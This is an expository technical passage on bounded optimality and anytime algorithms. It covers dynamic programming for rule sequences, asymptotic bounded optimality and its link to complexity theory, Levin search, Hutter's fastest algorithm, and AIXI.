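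V = q₁[1 − P(T₁)] + (q₂ − q₁)[1 − P(T₂)] + … + (qₘ − qₘ₋₁)[1 − P(Tₘ)]

Each term is the improvement from one rule multiplied by the probability that the rule finishes in time. That improvement depends on which rule came just before and on the finishing time, but not on how the machine used the time before that. So if two sequences end with the same rule at the same time, the designer can keep the better one and discard the other.

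Number the rules in increasing order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t. The method fills in a table of these values using the formula

S(i, t) = max over k < i of { S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)[1 − P(t)] }

Here k is the rule that comes just before rule i, and k = 0 means that there is none, in which case S and q are both 0. For the original machine with the quality of rule 1 raised to 0.3, the entries that matter are these:

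| Last rule | Finishes at | Rule before it | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | none | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 s | none | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 s | 1 | 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30 |
| 3 | 7 s | none | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 3 | 9 s | 1 | 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28 |
| 3 | 12 s | 2 | 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 14 s | 2 | 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.30 |

The best program is the highest-valued one that ends with rule 3, and its value is 0.30. Tracing the entries back gives the sequence 1, 2, 3. Rule 3 adds nothing here, so the designer can drop it.

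If there are n rules and their run times add up to L time units, the table has about nL entries, and filling each one requires comparing at most n possible predecessors. The computation therefore takes O(n²L) steps (Theorem 3). For 40 rules with run times of 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million, roughly a millionth of the number of subsets.

Because of the factor L, this method does not quite run in polynomial time. Writing a run time in milliseconds instead of seconds adds only three digits to the input but makes the table a thousand times as long. Rounding the run times keeps the table small, and Russell and Subramanian say that standard techniques of this kind can get as close to the best value as one likes in polynomial time. They did not know whether an exact polynomial-time method exists for every distribution of deadlines. John Binder showed in 1994 that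 a method that can only look up the distribution's value at individual times needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) proves that a related scheduling problem is NP-hard, even if all the deadlines are known. In that problem, an agent works on several plans at once, such as taking a taxi or a bus to the airport, and has to finish the bus plan before the bus leaves. It tries to maximize the chance that at least one plan is ready in time. This result does not answer the question about the mail sorter, whose problem is trivial when the deadline is known. Also, every attempt in the planning problem adds to the chance of success, whereas the sorter's score depends only on the best rule it has finished.

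For some common distributions of deadlines, the table does not need to include time. If all deadlines in a range are equally likely, the chance that the deadline falls while a rule is running depends only on how long the rule takes, not on when it starts. Putting a new rule at the front of a sequence then has two effects that are easy to calculate. On the faster machine, for example, rule 3 alone has a value of 0.455. Running rule 1 first provides an answer of quality 0.3 during the 3.5 seconds that rule 3 takes, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. It also delays rule 3 by one second, which subtracts 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The total is 0.49, as in the table of sequences.

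This shortcut reduces the work to O(n²) steps if the range of deadlines is long enough for all the rules to finish (Theorem 4). If it is not, the best program may have to leave out the highest-quality rule, and the designer must also check every other possible last rule, which takes O(n³) steps (Theorem 5). If the deadline follows an exponential distribution, so that it is equally likely to arrive in the next second however long the machine has been waiting, the work again takes O(n²) steps (Theorem 6).

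### The simulation

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated sorter with a choice of 40 networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to read a letter, in one-second steps. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of the letters correctly. A one-second network is then right 59% of the time, a two-second network 83%, and a six-second network more than 99%. The machine could always fall back on a rule that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin.

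They compared four ways of choosing a program:

- the bounded-optimal sequence
- the best single network
- the network whose run time equals the average time between letters, so that it finishes in about 50% of cases
- the network that finishes in 90% of cases

Each of the single networks also had the reject rule in front of it. The time between letters followed a Poisson distribution, and Russell and Subramanian varied its average. They scored the programs by utility per second, so a fast feeder raised a program's score and rejected letters lowered it.

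The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher than the single network on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them. A single network that is still running when the next letter arrives has to reject the current one, whereas a sequence usually has an answer from a shorter network. When letters arrived every 1 to 4 seconds, running a few short networks worked better than running a single longer one.

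Both rules of thumb were unreliable. Choosing the network that finishes half the time was as good as the best single network when letters arrived at least every two seconds, but much worse when the average interval was more than five seconds. The 90% rule did badly when letters came quickly but caught up when they came slowly. Russell and Subramanian attribute this improvement to the assumed accuracy curve, on which all networks that run for more than six seconds are almost equally accurate.

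In a second experiment they kept the average interval at 20 seconds and varied how much the intervals differed from one another. With no variation the deadline is fixed, and by Theorem 1 a single network is enough. As the variation increased, the best sequence increasingly outperformed the best single network, while its own performance hardly changed. They conclude that an agent facing unpredictable demands should probably have a range of responses, from quick and crude to slow and careful. This is plausible, but the simulation used no real letters and supports the conclusion only for one smooth accuracy curve.

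### Answers that the machine can check

The proof treats each rule as a black box with a single average quality. The machine can't check whether it has read a particular letter correctly, so it can't stop early when the address is clear or spend longer when the handwriting is bad. Theorem 2 depends on this. Suppose each second of run time lowers a program's value by 0.05, and the machine can choose between rule 1, which has quality 0.3 and takes 2 seconds, and rule 3, which has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The best program is rule 3 alone, worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. But suppose the machine could also check instantly whether rule 1 had read the letter correctly, and ran rule 3 only if it had not. Even if rule 3 reads every letter that rule 1 can, so that running both does not improve accuracy, the average run time falls from 7 seconds to 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.9, and the value rises to 0.355.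 The sequence is then slightly better than either rule alone.

Designers of AI systems now use sequences of this kind. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a system that first gives every programming task to a small language model with a time limit. If the small model's solution passes the task's tests, the system stops. Otherwise a larger model starts over. Most tasks come without tests, so the system in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) uses a confidence score instead, and passes a question to the next model whenever the score for the current answer is below a threshold. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. The analysis also accounts for this, so it needs more than a fixed quality for each model to find the best program.

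### Rules that share their work

The sorter's networks share no computation, so a longer network processes the image from scratch even if a shorter one has just done much the same processing. Russell and Subramanian suggest further work on rules that use one another's results.

In *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025) worked with YOLO, a family of neural networks that detect objects in images. They added exits partway through a network so that it could return a rough answer before it had finished, and compared it with running three separate YOLO networks in order of size, as the mail sorter does. The network with exits reached the same accuracy in half the time, though the exits somewhat reduced its final accuracy. Graphics processors are also not built to be interrupted, so making a network interruptible slows it down on them.

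The method for choosing exits closely resembles the 1995 method. Kuhse and colleagues weight each moment by the likelihood of an interruption, then search for the order of computation that maximizes the area under the performance profile. The search takes a few seconds once they have measured the quality of every exit. Always going to the nearest exit, or always to the most accurate one, matched the search's result with nine exits but was several percent worse with fifteen.

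The mail-sorter theorems remain true because they are about the best sequence of separate rules. But a provably best program of that form may still perform far worse than the best program the sorter's chip can run.

One can also train a single program to have a good profile. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* with a small language model that writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. They cut the reasoning off at several lengths, made the model answer each time, and rewarded it for its average score, weighted by the probability of each cut-off. This is the value formula for a random deadline, with length of text in place of time. These models did better at every length than a model trained with a standard method that rewards only the final answer. However, a version of their method that rewarded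 only the answer at full length also beat the standard method at every length, so part of the gain came from other changes to the training.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticizes Qi and colleagues for keeping the probabilities of the cut-offs fixed as the model improves. If the probabilities are meant to help train the model, changing them during training may well work better. But if they describe how often users will interrupt the model, they are part of the task environment, and the finished program has to be judged using those probabilities.

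### Wrong probabilities

The construction takes the qualities, the run times and the distribution of deadlines as given. A designer can estimate the qualities from examples, and Russell and Subramanian show that small errors in them cause only a small loss. Errors in the distribution of deadlines can cause a larger loss. Suppose the designer chooses rule 1 followed by rule 2 because all deadlines up to 10 seconds seem equally likely, but the deadline is always 6 seconds. The program then scores 0.3 on every letter, when rule 2 alone would have scored 0.5.

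Later work on more robust programs concerns contract algorithms, which must know their run time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped early. A system can still handle interruptions by running such an algorithm repeatedly, for longer each time. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, showed how to choose the best sequence of runs, whether or not the probabilities of different deadlines are known.

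*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) combines the two cases. Its schedules guarantee that, whenever the interruption comes, the longest finished run took at least a quarter of the elapsed time, which is the most any schedule can guarantee. If the designer's distribution is also correct, the average length of the longest finished run can be brought arbitrarily close to 36% of the average time available, or better. For some distributions, no schedule with the guarantee can exceed 36%. The mail sorter's dynamic programme offers no such guarantee, because it maximizes only the expected score under the assumed distribution.

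### Decisions that affect later ones

The hardest assumption to remove is that the letters are independent. Suppose the feeder supplied a new letter as soon as the machine had dealt with the last one. Speed would then be valuable in itself. Rule 1, with a quality of 0.3, would yield 0.15 per second, while rules 2 and 3 would each yield only 0.10, so the least accurate rule would be the best to use all day.

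Chess violates the assumption in two ways. A move changes the positions the player faces later, and time spent on one move is unavailable for the next. The right amount of thought for a move therefore depends on how the program will play the rest of the game. Russell and Subramanian suggest extending their results to decisions with delayed rewards, but none of these six theorems covers such decisions.

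## Optimality up to a constant factor and its link to complexity theory

A small change in a machine's speed can change which program is best for it. In the mail-sorting example with rule 1 at quality 0.3, a chip just over 10% faster has a different best program, so a proof of optimality for one chip may not hold for the next model. Russell and Subramanian compare this with complexity theory, which ignores constant factors so that its results do not depend on the processor. There, replacing an O(n²) sorting method with an O(n log n) one counts as progress, but replacing a multiplication by 2 with a faster bit shift does not. Ignoring constant factors also lets theorists analyse an algorithm that calls other algorithms without knowing exactly how fast each one is.

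Asymptotic bounded optimality makes the same allowance for constant factors when judging agent programs. Roughly, a program has this property if it would match every rival once its own machine was faster by some fixed factor. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) presents it as a fallback for cases where designers cannot achieve bounded optimality itself. A finite machine always has a bounded-optimal program, so the difficulty is finding one.

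### The two definitions

Let n measure the complexity of an environment, such as the number of cities in a routing problem. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program l is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

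Here kM is a version of M that runs k times as fast, while the competing program runs on M itself. In a second version of the definition, kM has k times as much memory instead.

If the designer has a probability distribution over environments, the average-case definition applies. It requires a constant k such that, for every rival l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

There is no n₀ because the average already covers environments of every size.

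The mail sorter shows why allowing a constant factor is useful. On the original machine, rule 1 followed by rule 3 scores 0.28, and the best program scores 0.30. On a machine k times as fast, the sequence 1, 3 scores 0.7 − 0.42/k, which reaches 0.30 at k = 1.05. At higher speeds it soon becomes the best program. A designer who accepts a factor of 1.05 in speed can therefore keep this program through every later upgrade.

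Some programs fall short however large the constant factor k is. The sequence 1, 2 can never score above 0.5 because it lacks rule 3. On a machine four times as fast as the original, the sequence 1, 3 scores 0.595, so no value of k makes 1, 2 asymptotically bounded-optimal on that machine.

Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs will usually stay good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. They exclude machines so small that a minor change alters the best design, and machines so powerful that they can compute ideal decisions in time.

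### Why the constant speeds up the machine

Complexity theory treats a machine k times as fast as equivalent to k times as long to run, but the two differ for an agent. For example, if each second of running time lowers the value by 0.05, rule 3 is worth 0.35 to the mail sorter. Allowing it 14 seconds doesn't change this, since it still finishes after 7. A machine twice as fast finishes after 3.5 seconds, which raises the value to 0.525.

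Agent programs control their own thinking time and trade it against the quality of their answers, so a designer cannot simply let a program run k times longer. The designer could slow down the whole environment instead, but Russell and Subramanian consider that a less realistic version of the same idea.

### Classical algorithms as a special case

Complexity theorists call an algorithm optimal if no other algorithm for the problem has a lower growth rate. Let T*(n) be an algorithm's longest running time on any input of size n. Russell and Subramanian define an algorithm a as classically optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every algorithm a′ that solves the same problem and every n above n₀,

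T*ₐ(n) ≤ k T*ₐ′(n)

They then describe a task environment that suits such algorithms. The input arrives as the first percept. A program earns u(T) for outputting a correct solution after time T and 0 for a wrong answer, where u is always positive and falls as T rises. The machine is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Theorem 8 states that a program is classically optimal for a problem exactly when it is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal in this environment. To see why, take a program l that always answers correctly. Because u falls with time, the program gets its lowest value on the input that takes it longest. A machine k times as fast divides that time by k, so

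V*(l, kM, n) = u(T*ₗ(n)/k)

A correct rival on the original machine has a lowest value of u(T*ₗ′(n)). Since u is decreasing, l does at least as well exactly when T*ₗ(n)/k ≤ T*ₗ′(n). Multiplying by k gives the classical condition, T*ₗ(n) ≤ kT*ₗ′(n). A rival that gets some input of size n wrong has a lowest value of 0, so it cannot beat l.

For example, suppose the fastest sorting program takes 2n log₂ n steps. A program that takes 10n log₂ n steps matches it on a machine five times as fast. A program that takes n² steps needs a machine about 50 times as fast to sort a thousand items and about 25,000 times as fast to sort a million, so no fixed speedup k is enough for all n.

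The argument does not depend on the exact shape of u, so someone who needs the answer within a second and someone who can wait a week would agree on which programs are optimal.

The definitions as written have a problem because they fix k and n₀ before the rival. For every input size above n₀, a universal Turing machine can run some program that contains a table of the answers to all inputs of that size. If the answers are short, this rival takes only about as many steps as it needs to read the input. Taken literally, the definitions would therefore rule out every algorithm that takes more than linear time. *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in sorting the points of a network by distance. An algorithm made for one particular network can start from the correct order and merely verify it in linear time, and no general algorithm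 can match all such rivals.

The natural fix is to let k and n₀ depend on the rival, and the proof of Theorem 8 still works. On a machine that can run only finitely many programs, it makes no difference whether k and n₀ are chosen before or after the rival, because the largest k and n₀ that any rival requires will work for all of them.

### One program for every deadline

A designer may not know what time pressure an agent will face, so Russell and Subramanian look for a *universal* program, one that is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the deadline, the distribution of deadlines or the value lost per second. The time pressure may affect how much an action is worth at a given time, but not which of two actions is better.

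They use a construction that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The designer chooses a program for each of a series of known deadlines, each twice as long as the last, and the machine runs these programs one after another. With the original three rules, written as (quality, seconds), namely (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7), the programs are as follows:

- for a deadline of 1 second, do nothing, because no rule finishes in time
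- for 2 seconds, run rule 1
- for 4 seconds, run rule 1 again
- for 8 seconds, run rule 3

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. On the original machine, rule 1 followed by rule 2 is a best program. The table compares it with the universal program on a machine four times as fast, where rule 1 takes 0.5 seconds and rule 3 takes 1.75.

| Time of interruption | Universal program, fast machine | Rules 1 and 2, original machine |
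|---|---|---|
| before 0.5 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 s | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.75 s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.75 to 7 s | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| after 7 s | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The universal program's answer is never worse. Its expected score is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for rules 1 and 2. Most of this difference comes from the hardware, since the universal program would score only 0.16 on the original machine. On the fast machine, the best program designed for this distribution of deadlines would score 0.58, so not knowing the distribution lowers the expected score by only about 0.03.

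A machine four times as fast is always enough. Suppose the programs run one after another and take 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on seconds on the original machine. The 4-second program finishes after 7 seconds and the 8-second program after 15. Just before 15 seconds, the longest finished program is the 4-second one, which took slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. An interruption is always worst just before a program finishes, and even then this fraction never falls below a quarter. A machine four times as fast does 4t seconds of the original machine's work in t seconds. By time t, it has therefore finished a program designed for a deadline of at least t, and no program on the original machine can have a better answer by then.

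If the separate programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, their largest constant factor multiplies the universal program's own factor of four. For example, if the worst of them needs a machine three times as fast, the universal program may need one twelve times as fast.

According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve this factor, the best possible on a single processor. More processors reduce the speed that each one needs. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, proved that the best possible factor for m processors is

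(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

This factor is about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1 for three, and it approaches 1 as more are added. Total computation still rises, because two processors at 2.6 times the original speed do more work than one at four times that speed.

A prediction of the deadline can also help. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe schedules that need a factor of only two if a single predicted deadline is exactly right, and no more than four if it is wrong. However, an arbitrarily small error can bring the factor back to almost four, because such a schedule finishes a long run exactly at the predicted moment, and an interruption just before then wastes the whole run.

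### Knowing when to stop

A universal program also needs a rule for stopping. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can run until the signal arrives. By Theorem 10, a program that does this is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every distribution of deadlines.

If each second of delay has a known penalty instead, the right time to stop depends on that penalty, which the universal program does not contain. Theorem 9 covers this case by giving the program an aspiration level, the quality that a program designed for that penalty would have reached when it acted. The universal program stops as soon as it has an answer of that quality, which on the faster machine happens no later than it would for the specialized program.

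At 0.05 per second, for example, the best program for the original machine is rule 3, so the aspiration level is 0.7. The universal program reaches this level after 2.75 seconds on the fast machine and scores 0.56, compared with 0.35 for rule 3 on the original machine.

Such a program can match its rivals on the slower machine while wasting most of the faster machine's capacity. If each second of computation lowers the score by 0.15, running any rule on the original machine loses more than its answer gains, so the best program there gives up immediately and scores 0. The aspiration level is then 0, and the universal program also gives up immediately. This meets the definition, even though running rule 3 on the fast machine would have scored 0.44. The designer also has to know what quality the specialized program would reach, which may be hard to determine without first designing that program.

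Neither theorem covers an uncertain deadline that comes without a signal.

### Building larger systems

Large systems often pass the output of one program to another. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the example of a speech recognizer that classifies the speaker's gender and accent, proposes several possible utterances and then checks which makes linguistic sense. The designer must divide the available time among these steps.

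Consider a repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then chooses a treatment. Suppose x seconds of diagnosis give a quality of 1 − e^(−x), y seconds of choosing a treatment give 1 − e^(−0.5y), and the system's score is the sum of the two. If 6 seconds are available, the best division is the one at which an extra moment would be equally useful to either step:

e^(−x) = 0.5e^(−0.5(6 − x))

The solution is x = (ln 2 + 3)/1.5, or about 2.46 seconds for diagnosis, which leaves 3.54 for treatment. The total score is 1.744, compared with 1.727 for an equal division. Diagnosis gets less time because it improves faster and so has less left to gain after the first few seconds.

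For larger systems, Zilberstein showed that finding the best division of time is NP-complete "in the strong sense", meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. So rounding the run times, which makes the mail sorter's problem manageable, would not remove the difficulty here. But the problem becomes easy if no result feeds into more than one later step, better input always leads to better output, and each step has a limited number of inputs. The designer can then work out the best division for one step at a time, and the total work grows only in proportion to the size of the system. If two steps share a result, this method fails because the designer can't choose their times independently. For such systems, Zilberstein offers approximate methods that aren't guaranteed to find the best division.

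Once designers can divide any known amount of time among a system's components, they can run the whole system with doubling deadlines, so the factor of four applies once to the system rather than to every component. Russell and Subramanian point out that the result is optimal only among combinations of the given components. A different program might do better on the same machine.

### What the constants can hide

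The definitions put no limit on the constant factor k. In an environment with finitely many situations, any program that eventually returns the ideal action is average-case asymptotically bounded-optimal, because a fast enough machine would run it in time. Even the full minimax chess program would qualify, with a k of around 10⁵⁰. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless k were enormous". Knowing that a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal is therefore of little use to a designer who doesn't know k.

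The constant n₀ can hide just as much. A real machine has a fixed amount of memory, and for many problems there is a size beyond which no program on it can always find the right answer. Every program's worst-case score on larger inputs is then 0, so even a program that is always wrong meets the worst-case definition. The definition is informative only for an idealized machine that can handle inputs of any size, or for tasks on which a real machine can still do something useful as the inputs grow.

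A better growth rate may also make no difference at practical sizes. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. In a network of n points with few connections per point, it takes about n log n steps. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(2/3) steps, which makes Dijkstra's asymptotically suboptimal. But both step counts leave out a constant factor. *Implementation and Brief Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025) calculates how large a network must be before the new algorithm is faster. If the new algorithm's constant is r times Dijkstra's, the two are equally fast when (log₂ n)^(1/3) = r, or n = 2^(r³). For r = 2 that is only 256 points, but for r = 3 it is 134 million, and for r = 5 about 4 × 10³⁷.

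*An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network* (2025) reports that BMSSP, the newer algorithm, was slower in every scenario tested on a payment network. The likely reasons include how it accesses memory and the extra data structures it maintains, though the experiments were not designed to separate these causes. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) quotes the programmer Rob Pike on the general problem: "Fancy algorithms are slow when N is small, and N is usually small."

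Programs that work well can also fail the worst-case definition. The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) cites it as an algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case but performs much better in practice. Since other methods for these problems run in polynomial time, no fixed k makes the usual versions of simplex match them on the worst inputs. Simplex could still be the better choice under the average-case definition if those inputs are rare enough.

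Constant factors matter even more for methods such as Levin search and Hutter's algorithm, which search through other programs and are optimal only up to constants that may be enormous. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* illustrates the problem with the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but still loses.

### NP-hardness and inputs of limited size

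If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program solves every input of an NP-hard problem. Theorem 8 then implies that a program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the corresponding classical environment must also take more than polynomial time. This does not determine how long the best program takes on inputs of up to, say, a thousand bits.

An exponential running time can be short over such a range. For example, a program that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, but it takes at most 1.03n steps for every n from 1 to 1,000. At n = 2,000 it takes about a million steps, more than 500 times n. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) defines how large the hidden constant must be for an algorithm to stay within a given growth rate over a finite range, and compares the constant for the first half of the range with that for the whole range. If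 the two are close, the algorithm appears to have that growth rate within the range. Here, a linear rate fits up to n = 1,000 but clearly does not fit up to n = 2,000. Nobody knows an exact method this fast for NP-hard problems in general, but NP-hardness alone does not rule one out at these sizes.

If the size of the inputs is limited, a lookup table can answer all of them in linear time, as long as it fits in memory. To prove that no program on a particular machine can solve all inputs of a given size by a deadline, one would have to show that every program that fits in the machine's memory takes too many steps on at least one of those inputs. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show this for any particular size.

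The best program may also get some inputs wrong. A delivery company with a minute to plan each route might do best with a program that usually finds a route within 1% of the shortest. How high such a program can score depends on which routes the company has to plan and how much the extra distance costs, so the difficulty of finding the exact shortest route does not determine it.

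## Programs that search through all other programs

A designer who does not know the best program for a problem can write one that tries out all the others. Several programs of this kind are provably as fast as every rival in a large class, up to a constant, although their designers knew nothing about the rivals in advance. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the rival.

### Levin search

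Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, published the first of these methods in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check. Given a value x and a function g that a program can compute quickly, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x. For example, factoring 8,633 means finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Checking the pair 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

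Levin search runs all programs at once but gives them unequal shares of the computer's time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half as many. No program may be the beginning of another, so the shares add up to no more than 1. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. If an l-bit program would find and check an answer in T steps, the search takes at most 2^l × T steps.

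An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in phases, with time budgets of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a phase with a budget of B steps, each l-bit program runs for B/2^l steps, if that is at least one.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It first gets enough time in the phase with a budget of 2³⁰ steps, which gives it 1,024. The phases up to and including that one take about 2³¹, or 2.1 billion, steps in total. On a computer that performs a million steps a second, the program alone would take a millisecond, but the search takes 36 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the search time. With the same running time, a 30-bit program takes 25 days to find, and a 50-bit program, which is about as long as six letters of text, takes about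 73,000 years.

The slowdown factor depends on the length of the successful program but not on the size of the problem. As problems get larger, Levin search's running time therefore grows at the same rate as that of the fastest program for them, whichever that is. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds a solution in polynomial time to any NP problem that has one. A program that contains a lookup table is very long, so Levin search is enormously slower by comparison.

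An even simpler scheme puts all programs in a list. It runs the first program at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. This slows down the k-th program by a factor of 2^k, a much larger factor than in Levin search. The scheme as a whole can still be slower than Levin search only by a fixed factor, because Levin search is itself a program on the list, as Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. If Levin search takes 100 bits to write and the list is in order of length, that factor is around 2^(2¹⁰⁰).

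Making the successful program shorter can reduce the factor. As Chedid recounts, Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a search should keep its solutions to earlier problems, so that new programs can refer to them instead of repeating their code. Picking one of 64 stored solutions takes 6 bits, so a program that calls three of them takes 18 bits, however long the solutions are, and its factor is only about 262,000. Researchers have used Levin search successfully on some difficult machine learning problems, though Hutter adds that it must be used carefully.

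### Hutter's fastest algorithm

For many problems, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Anyone can measure the length of a salesman's round trip, but that does not establish that no shorter trip exists. Hutter's algorithm replaces the check on each answer with a proof that the program is always right. The user supplies a specification of the problem, such as a program that is correct but slow. Three processes then share the computer:

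- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system of logic, in order of length. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same output as the specification, and does so within t(x) steps on every input x, it adds p and the time bound t to a list.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates the listed time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
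- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, until a run finishes.

Nobody has to know p, its time bound or the proof beforehand. For every program p that has such a proof, the total number of steps on input x is at most

5t(x) + d × (steps needed to calculate t(x)) + c

Here d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Suppose the best program has a time bound of 1,024 steps. A run of 1,024 steps may stop just before the program finishes, so the process may need a run of 2,048. The runs of 1, 2, 4, …, 2,048 steps add up to 4,095, about four times the bound. Since the third process gets only 80% of the computer's time, the total is about 5,119 steps, or about five times the bound. Giving this process a larger share brings the factor close to 4 but slows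 the search for proofs.

The other two terms now contain the exponential factor. Hutter calculates d as 40 × 2^(length of p + length of its time bound), and c as roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters or about one sentence, c is around 10³⁰⁹ steps. Until the first process finds a useful proof, the third runs the slow specification. On any input of practical size, the algorithm therefore behaves like a slowed-down copy of the program the user already had.

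Hutter uses the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, while a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes a constant times n^2.81. On large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would match Strassen's growth rate even if the user supplied only the school method. It would also match any faster method that has a proof of correctness and speed, even if nobody had discovered it. No computer will ever run the algorithm on matrices large enough for this to matter.

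The first process does not use the input, so a computer that solves the same problem repeatedly has to search for the proofs only once. In effect, Hutter's algorithm does its design-time search while in use.

The guarantee is weaker for programs without a time bound that is quick to calculate, such as some exact programs for the travelling salesman problem. A program's actual running time can always serve as its bound, but calculating it takes as long as running the program, so the multiplier on the running time becomes 5 + d, which is exponential again.

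Chedid proposes a simpler combination of the two methods and puts its running time at t(x) times a constant of order L², without the additive terms. This bound seems too low. His program cannot finish writing out an L-bit proof until its budget reaches L × 2^L steps, but he just assumes that the search ends within t(x) steps. The exponential delay remains on inputs that p solves in fewer than L × 2^L steps.

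### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For some functions, for example, any program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on forever. Hutter notes that the programs in such a sequence get ever longer, and that no algorithm can generate the sequence. His own algorithm avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that have proofs of correctness and speed.

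This is consistent with the claim that every machine has a best program, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many of Blum's programs. If they take up 1, 2, 3 megabytes and so on, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of the first eight, but the ninth is not in L_M. The later programs may also be faster only on inputs too large for the machine ever to receive. In any case, bounded optimality ranks programs by their expected score in a task environment, not by how quickly their running time grows.

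Blum's theorem matters to a designer who keeps adding memory, because each larger machine may need a different program. The theorem also shows that some problems have no classically optimal program. By Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 8, the environments corresponding to those problems have no asymptotically bounded-optimal program.

### AIXI

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm compute answers to questions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) applies the same approach to agents that have to act in an unknown environment. Each percept includes a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward up to some final step m.

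His ideal agent, AIXI, treats every program q as a possible description of its environment and gives it the weight 2^(−length of q). It ignores the programs that would have produced different percepts from the ones it has received. At step k it considers every policy p that agrees with its actions so far, finds the one with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (reward that p collects in q from step k to step m)

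and takes the next action of that policy. The sum runs over all the remaining programs q.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Under the 10-bit program, action A leads to a total reward of 1 and action B to 0. Under the 12-bit program, A leads to 0 and B to 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so A is worth 4 × 1 = 4 and B is worth 1 × 3 = 3. AIXI therefore takes action A. If the reward does not come, AIXI drops the 10-bit program and relies on the 12-bit one.

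AIXI is perfectly rational, given probabilities that favor short programs. It is also uncomputable, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever output its next percept. A program can propose actions that eventually settle on the right one, but there is no way to tell when this has happened. AIXI's agent function is therefore outside every machine's feasible set.

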